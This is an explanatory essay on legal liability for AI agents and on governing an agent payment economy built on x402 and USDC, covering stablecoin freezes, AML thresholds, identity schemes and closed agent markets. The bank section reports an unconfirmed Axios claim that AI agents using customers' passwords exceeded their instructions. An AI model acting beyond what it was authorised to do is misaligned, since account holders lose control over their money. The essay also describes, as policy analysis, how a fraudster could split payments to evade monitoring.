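Some writers would instead hold the agent responsible. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and pay fines, so a legal person does not have to be a living thing. Seng and Tan saw a possible shift in judicial thinking when an Australian judge accepted in 2021 that an AI system called DABUS could be an inventor. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2022.

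An agent might not need new rights if it could run a company. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described such a company in a 1986 book, which JURIST's lawyer summarises. The company gradually replaces its workers with machines and lets computers make its decisions. It then buys back all its own shares, so it has no human owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. The courier could sue the company by name, like any other, without proving that the software was a person.

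Krook describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to group all of one user's AI agents into an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that could make contracts and spend money on the user's behalf. Agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, which makes it hard to decide which one broke a promise. But the A-corp would remain after a particular copy had gone, and a court could fine or bankrupt it.

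Giving agents the right to make contracts and own property would help outsiders. The courier would have a fund to claim against, even if she couldn't trace the user. The agents would also have something to lose, so a fine might affect what they did.

#### Would a penalty work?

Krook doubts that anyone can usefully punish software. If a court bans one copy of an agent, the user can start another. Banning the whole model would punish every other user's copies for what one copy did. He adds that agents have no bodies to imprison and feel no guilt.

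The lack of guilt may matter less than he thinks. Companies don't feel guilt either, and fines still influence them because they cost money. An agent told to make a profit could likewise treat an expected fine as a cost. The trouble is that it can't lose money it doesn't have. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *W* the money in the agent's wallet, the expected penalty is at most

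*p* × min(*F*, *W*)

If an agent has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $10,000, the expected penalty should be $1,000. But if the fine can only be collected from the agent's wallet, and the wallet holds $300, the expected penalty is only $30. Any crime that brings in more than $30 would then be worth committing for an agent designed only to maximize profit, and raising the fine would make no difference. An owner who regularly moved the profits out of the wallet could keep the expected penalty low permanently.

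#### A shield for the people behind it

The same calculation applies to victims. Suppose a car hits the courier during the delivery, and the client is legally responsible for $20,000 of her medical bills. If the client is the soft-drinks company, she can claim against everything it owns. If the client is an A-corp with $300, she may get only $300. The company would have kept the benefit of the agent's work and left the risk with the A-corp.

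This is the strongest objection to giving agents legal standing, though it applies more to limited liability than to the A-corp itself. Human owners already use companies with few assets in this way, and the law can require a minimum amount of capital, make the owners buy insurance, or let courts claim money from owners who abuse the arrangement. All of these rules could apply to an A-corp. Krook sees remaining gaps in the proposal and concludes that the user's own liability still has to be considered directly.

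A less ambitious proposal, which Krook attributes to Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would require agents to obey the law without giving them full personhood. Developers might then have a duty to build law-following agents, and anyone who deploys an agent that breaks the law might be strictly liable. This would add duties for people who have assets and can change the software, whereas personhood alone might reduce their duties.

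So when an ordinary business runs the agent, separate legal standing for the agent gives the courier nothing she doesn't already have under UNCITRAL's rule, and it could leave her worse off. It would be more useful when an agent keeps running after its owner has died or can't be found. A funded A-corp might then be the only thing the courier could sue, but someone would have to have funded it before the owner died or disappeared.

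## How could an economy of agents be governed?

Suppose somebody sets up an agent that sells photo checks and makes up every answer. In three months it takes $40,000 in USDC from companies in many countries, in 100,000 payments of 40 cents each. A company that bought a thousand false checks may have a good legal claim, but it probably won't sue a stranger abroad over $400. So stopping the fraud falls to those who handle many payments at once, or who control whether the fraudster can exchange his USDC for dollars.

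| Who acts | What they can see | What they can stop | How the fraudster can avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer on the ledger, but names only for direct customers | Any further movement of the coins at an address | Change the coins for another cryptocurrency first |
| Wallet service or facilitator | The payments it signs or submits | Those payments | Keep his own key and submit payments himself |
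| Bank | The account holder and the dollars that come and go | Logins and transfers | Use another bank, or spend the stablecoins directly |
| Marketplace | Listings, messages, finished work and complaints | Listings, and money still in escrow | Open a new account or sell elsewhere |
| Identity service | The person behind an agent | Sales to buyers who insist on a verified owner | Borrow or buy somebody else's identity |
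| Supervisor of the whole market | Patterns across all of the above | Flows through any business that must obey it | Trade through businesses in other countries |

No authority yet supervises agents' markets as a whole, so the last row describes a proposal.

### The issuer can freeze the money

Circle can block an address in the smart contract that records USDC balances, after which nobody can move the coins held there. The *GENIUS Act* (2025), the first comprehensive U.S. federal law on stablecoins, allows approved issuers to operate only if they can carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins or prevent their transfer. An order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. An investigator could take an agent's address from a buyer's payment record and seek an order without knowing who owns the agent.

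This power covers almost the whole market, because 99.6 percent of the x402 money that Hodge traced was in USDC. A mistaken freeze could therefore ruin an honest seller. If the seller's agent can't pay for a model and a server, it may stop running long before a court hears the appeal.

Circle usually doesn't know who owns an address. The soft-drinks company probably bought its USDC from an exchange, in which case only the exchange dealt with Circle. US regulators call dealings with the issuer the primary market. An ordinary x402 purchase belongs to the secondary market, which the law firm Sidley describes as payments in which the issuer takes part only through a smart contract.

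Two offices of the US Treasury, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), have proposed rules on money laundering and sanctions for stablecoin issuers. Their *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would require issuers to assess their risks, keep records, check sanctions lists and report suspicious transactions. The reporting duty would cover only the primary market, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Treasury's Proposed Rule Brings Stablecoin Issuers Into the BSA Framework* (2026). But issuers would also have to be able to block and freeze payments on the secondary market, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, even though they would have no general duty to look for such payments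 there.

A proposal on identity checks followed in June. It would cover only issuers' direct customers because the agencies considered a "global" requirement unfeasible, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. They are probably right, since anyone can create an address in a moment and Circle would have to identify huge numbers of people it never deals with. But under the proposal, the fraudster would remain anonymous to Circle if he always went through an exchange.

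Much of this remained at the proposal stage in November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finished its own rule on 21 October. In *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule For Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), WilmerHale expects the rule to cover most issuers when it takes effect with the Act on 18 January 2027. The rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to the Treasury's proposals. For an agent, the rule's main benefit is that the coins in its wallet should keep their value, because issuers must hold reserves worth at least as much as their coins and generally redeem coins within two business days.

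The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023, also puts its main duties on issuers and service companies. Only a bank or a licensed electronic-money institution may issue a coin tied to a single official currency, and holders can redeem it at face value at any time.

The fraudster can escape a freeze by exchanging his USDC for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. He could also choose a stablecoin from an issuer that ignores American orders. From July 2028 the GENIUS Act bars service companies from selling Americans a stablecoin whose issuer lacks approval. This ban does not apply to direct transfers between two individuals, or to payments from a wallet whose key an individual holds himself.

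### Too small to notice, too many to check

Banks and payment companies have long used thresholds to decide which transactions to check. Hodge points out that agents' payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed for people will flag either almost none of them or almost all of them.

Each payment the fraudster receives is 40 cents. The Treasury's proposal would require issuers to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, the threshold that already applies to banks, according to American Banker's *Treasury proposes AML rules for stablecoin issuers*. He would need 12,500 payments to reach it. American rules allow a bank to add related payments together, but someone first has to notice that they are related. He receives about 1,100 payments a day, so a limit on the number of payments would catch him at once. It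 would also catch every honest seller with as many customers.

Very small payments are an expensive way to hide money. Moving $10,000 in payments of $0.006 would take about 1.7 million transactions and cost $2,000 in gas at August's rate on Base. Moving it in one-dollar payments would take 10,000 transactions and cost $12. A money launderer would therefore probably choose payments far larger than the typical half-cent purchase but too small to attract attention individually.

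Agents could make huge numbers of small payments without exceeding MiCA's limits. An issuer must stop issuing a foreign-currency coin such as USDC if its use for everyday payments within one currency area exceeds the limits. These are a million transactions and €200 million a day, averaged over a quarter, and the wording suggests that payments must exceed both. A million daily purchases at $0.006 come to only $6,000, so agents could far exceed the limit on number without coming near the limit on value.

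Hodge wants monitoring built for volume rather than value. His company sells monitoring, but the idea is sensible. A useful system would track how much an address received in a week, how many separate buyers paid it and how quickly the money moved on. It would still work poorly with batch settlement, where thousands of purchases appear on the ledger as a deposit and a few withdrawals. Batching makes the visible payments fewer and larger, so the old value thresholds would work better, but only the buyer and the seller would have records of the separate purchases.

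### Wallet services and facilitators

A custody service knows its customer and signs each payment the customer's agent makes. It could refuse to move the fraudster's $40,000 after the first complaints, so he would probably keep the key himself. The GENIUS Act includes custodians among the "digital asset service providers" it regulates but excludes developers of software for people who hold their own keys. This exclusion makes sense because such a developer never controls the money and can't freeze it.

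Facilitators are harder to classify because they submit other people's transfers without holding the money. The Act covers businesses that transfer digital assets "to a third party", which may or may not include facilitators. Coinbase's facilitator refuses sanctioned addresses, but a seller can bypass it.

Sanctions also bind the buyer. The soft-drinks company is not allowed to pay a sanctioned person, even if its agent chose the seller in half a second and no employee saw the name. The program that enforces the company's spending limits could check each address against the published sanctions list before the wallet signs. The check would cost almost nothing and would catch known addresses, but a sanctioned seller can also create a new address at almost no cost.

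### Banks that keep agents out

On 22 October 2026, Reuters reported that major US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, Axios had reported the same day that Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were dealing with such agents. Some customers had given an agent their username and password, which it used to log in as them.

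A bank can see which account someone has logged into but may not know whether a person or a program is using it. The customer may also have consented to some of a program's actions but not others. If she asks an assistant to review her spending, she may not expect it to pay a bill, but the bank receives the same valid password for either task.

There is little evidence of harm. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim about agents exceeding their instructions came from Axios alone. Neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. The banks seem to be taking precautions rather than responding to widespread theft.

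They may have commercial reasons too. Wurster said that Schwab wanted control over authentication "and the experience", as quoted in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. A customer whose assistant does all her banking never sees the bank's own offers and can compare other banks more easily. Still, a bank that may have to refund a disputed transfer has a fair reason to want to know who made it.

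Several banks are settling on a compromise in which agents can read account data but not make payments. Citigroup allows read-only access through approved companies, and Schwab plans an MCP connection that can't move money. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, and the bank is working out who should be liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

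Under Moynihan's rule, the employee could still approve one transfer of $20 from the company's account to the agent's wallet and let the agent spend it. The bank would then control how much money enters the agents' economy but not what happens to it there. If banks make even such transfers difficult, owners may keep larger balances in stablecoins, where they have less protection from theft.

Banks have a better chance of catching the fraudster when he converts his USDC to dollars. He will probably sell it through an exchange and withdraw the money to a bank. By then it may be a single transfer of $40,000, well above the value thresholds, and the exchange and the bank normally both know his name. He can avoid them by spending the coins directly, but few landlords or supermarkets accept USDC.

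### Marketplaces that read the complaints

A marketplace is the most likely to discover that the agent's work is false, because it has the listing, the answers and the buyers' complaints. Issuers, facilitators and banks can see the payments but not the photographs. The marketplace can remove the listing and withhold any money still in escrow. If it releases payments after a week and discovers the fraud after a month, it will already have paid out three quarters of the money.

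A marketplace that earns a fee on each sale loses income when it bans a busy seller, even a fraudulent one. It would have more reason to ban fraudulent sellers if the law made it refund buyers after it had ignored repeated complaints. But a banned seller can return under another name, as dishonest clients can after a site screens out their bounties, or sell through x402 without a marketplace.

### Tying an agent to a person

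At a hearing of the House Financial Services Committee on 2 September 2026, Circle's Heath Tarbert told lawmakers that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. The lawmakers pressed Circle on which identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle profits when people use more USDC, but Tarbert is right that an agent may need to pay outside office hours. The lawmakers' question is more pressing at those hours because few people will be at work to notice a mistake.

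The GENIUS Act defines a "person" as a human being, company or other organisation, so customer checks have to trace an agent to one of these. Registries such as ERC-8004 don't reliably provide that link. Hodge notes that ownership claims there are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make one.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with the instance could use its identifier to look up information such as who to contact if it malfunctions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most justified when a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people, and the soft-drinks company's agent does both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to shared systems that trace actions to the people responsible, shape how agents deal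 with others, and detect and remedy harm.

Companies and researchers call similar schemes "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Gong lists the idea alongside records that can serve as evidence, ways to refer a decision to a human, liability rules and access for regulators. A buyer can use an identifier to find out who owns the photo-checking agent, but not whether the owner permitted this sale or whether the agent looked at the photographs.

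#### What it costs to show a name

The simplest scheme would publish the owner's name beside the agent's address, so a cheated buyer would know whom to sue. But the ledger is public, so a rival drinks maker could also see every payment the soft-drinks company made, and might work out from the sellers' addresses which markets the company was studying. Someone whose agent buys medical advice would lose far more privacy.

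An identity company could instead check who owns an agent and issue a digital credential that confirms only that a real, identified person is responsible for it. The company would reveal the owner's name if a court ordered it to. Cryptographic methods allow an agent to prove that it holds such a credential without showing which one, though the company then needs a protected way to trace the agent for the court. This gives honest users much more privacy, but it creates a store of names that thieves will want and lets the company decide who can trade.

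That power matters because the main attraction of x402 is that strangers can deal with each other immediately. A programmer without the right documents, or in a country the identity company doesn't serve, could lose access to buyers even if her work is excellent.

A seller could also put down a deposit instead of giving a name. The programmer might lock up $100 and lose it if buyers proved that her agent had cheated. This keeps her anonymous, but it excludes sellers who can't spare $100, and the fraudster would accept losing $100 to make $40,000. The deposit would have to grow with the seller's income, and somebody would have to judge the complaints.

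All of these schemes are vulnerable to stolen, borrowed and purchased identities. A poor student might sell his identity without knowing what the buyer will do with it, as in the black market for AI training accounts. Identifiers are most useful for finding ordinary companies whose agents make mistakes, because those companies have no reason to hide. They will be less useful for finding somebody who expects the police to look for him.

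### Walls around the agents' economy

Regulators could also shape the market in which agents trade instead of checking agents one by one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such markets by whether they emerge spontaneously or are designed, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily value passes between them and the human economy. They think current developments are leading to a vast, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned, and they argue for designing agent markets instead.

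x402 has designers, but nobody designed the market that grew around it. It is also very permeable. Anyone with USDC can spend it there, and anyone who receives USDC can sell it for dollars.

In a closed economy, twenty bottling companies might share their photo-checking software and spare computing time. Each company's agent would receive 1,000 credits a month to spend on either service, and nobody could buy credits or exchange them for money. The equal allowances would keep the richest company from outbidding the others. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers auctions between agents partly for the sake of fair sharing.

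In this economy, an agent stuck in a loop could waste the month's credits but couldn't empty the company's bank account. If the fraudster got in and collected 100,000 credits, he could spend them only on photo checks and computing time. The companies could also watch how agents bargain and change the rules before any money was at stake.

#### What a closed boundary gives up

The photographer can't pay her rent in credits, so the agents can't hire her. An outside firm with much better photo-checking software has no reason to join the group, and a member that has earned more credits than it can use has little reason to do more work. Prices are also less informative. If a check costs two credits and an hour of computing costs fifty, the companies know how the two compare, but not whether either would be cheaper to buy outside the group.

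Another problem is that value can leave an agent economy even if money can't cross its boundary. A company with spare credits could use them to have 1,000 of another firm's photographs checked, then charge that firm $20. The group could forbid anyone to take results out, but an agent economy has to let some value out to be worth having. The soft-drinks company, for example, joined to find out where its fridges are, and that information is useless if it stays inside.

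A partly open boundary may be more practical. Suppose each member could exchange credits for dollars but withdraw only $200 a day. The fraudster would need 200 days to withdraw $40,000, which would give buyers time to notice that the answers are false. An honest seller with the same income would wait just as long, so the group might raise the limit for sellers with a verified owner and a good record. But that would bring back the costs of identity checks and the weaknesses of ratings.

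#### When many agents make the same mistake

The strongest reason to limit permeability is that trouble among agents could spread to people. If hundreds of companies use the same model to choose suppliers, and it wrongly concludes that one supplier is about to fail, they may all cancel their orders within an hour. The supplier could then fail and its workers lose their jobs, even though each agent stayed within its spending limit. No company's own controls would have shown that the others were cancelling too.

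Stablecoins carry a similar risk, since software could react to a rumour about an issuer, and start a run on its coins, faster than people could. As a partial safeguard, the OCC's rule says that if customers ask to redeem more than 10 percent of an issuer's coins within 24 hours, the issuer must tell the OCC and get approval for any delay, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). The OCC had proposed to extend the deadline automatically, but dropped the idea after commenters argued that an automatic delay could add to the stress. An issuer needs to keep only 5 percent of its reserves immediately available, half of what the OCC first proposed, so it might have to sell other assets quickly during a run. Agents spend far too little today to cause one.

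An agent economy on public blockchains has no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading when prices fall too fast. If one facilitator stopped, sellers could use another or submit payments themselves. Stopping all USDC transfers would halt nearly all x402 payments, but it would also block people's wages and savings in USDC. A supervisor could more easily require large facilitators, marketplaces and exchanges to report unusual activity and pause it together. This would cover most payments as long as most go through a few businesses.

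Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what institutions markets of agents might need to work well. Human markets depend on institutions such as courts, company registers and accounting rules, which are designed for parties who stay identifiable for years and have something to lose. A photo-checking agent may exist for only an afternoon, in fifty copies, with three dollars in its wallet. If it cheated buyers, isolating its market from the wider economy would limit the damage, but the buyers still wouldn't know who owes them money.

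### The case for leaving most of it alone

Supporters of light regulation can point out that there is very little to regulate. Hodge estimates that probable agents spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. Regulators writing rules now would have to guess what agents will buy, and might end up with rules for a market that never appears.

Heavy rules would also favour large companies. Half of the x402 seller addresses in Coinbase's catalogue had each earned less than $4 in total by June 2026. A $2 identity check would cost each of these sellers more than half of those earnings. Visa and Coinbase would hardly notice the expense, and would face fewer small competitors. The web grew partly because anyone could put up a server without permission, and an open payment protocol offers sellers the same freedom.

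Under existing law, fraud by software is illegal, and a company generally has to keep the contracts its agent makes. One view is that governments should punish harm when it happens and let companies try different wallets, identifiers and marketplaces. Several of these could fail without hurting many people, but a bad identity system would be hard to replace if the law required it.

The argument is convincing for a seller that earns $4, but much less so for the fraudster. Each of his victims has lost too little to make it worth enforcing the laws that already protect them, and they may never learn his name. A seller with a large total income should therefore not be exempt just because each payment is small.

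Rules could depend on that total instead. Suppose marketplaces and facilitators had to verify a seller only after it had received $100. Of the 811 addresses in Coinbase's catalogue, 97 had earned that much, so about seven in eight could have kept selling without showing identification. The programmer could try out her idea anonymously and would have to identify herself only after it had brought in $100.

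The fraudster could divide his $40,000 among more than 400 addresses to keep each one below the limit. That would cost him very little, but he would still want to bring the money together to spend it. Regulators could apply the same limit to groups of addresses whose money ends up in one place, and require the exchange that converts it into dollars to ask where it came from. Some honest people who use the same wallet company would also have to answer that question.
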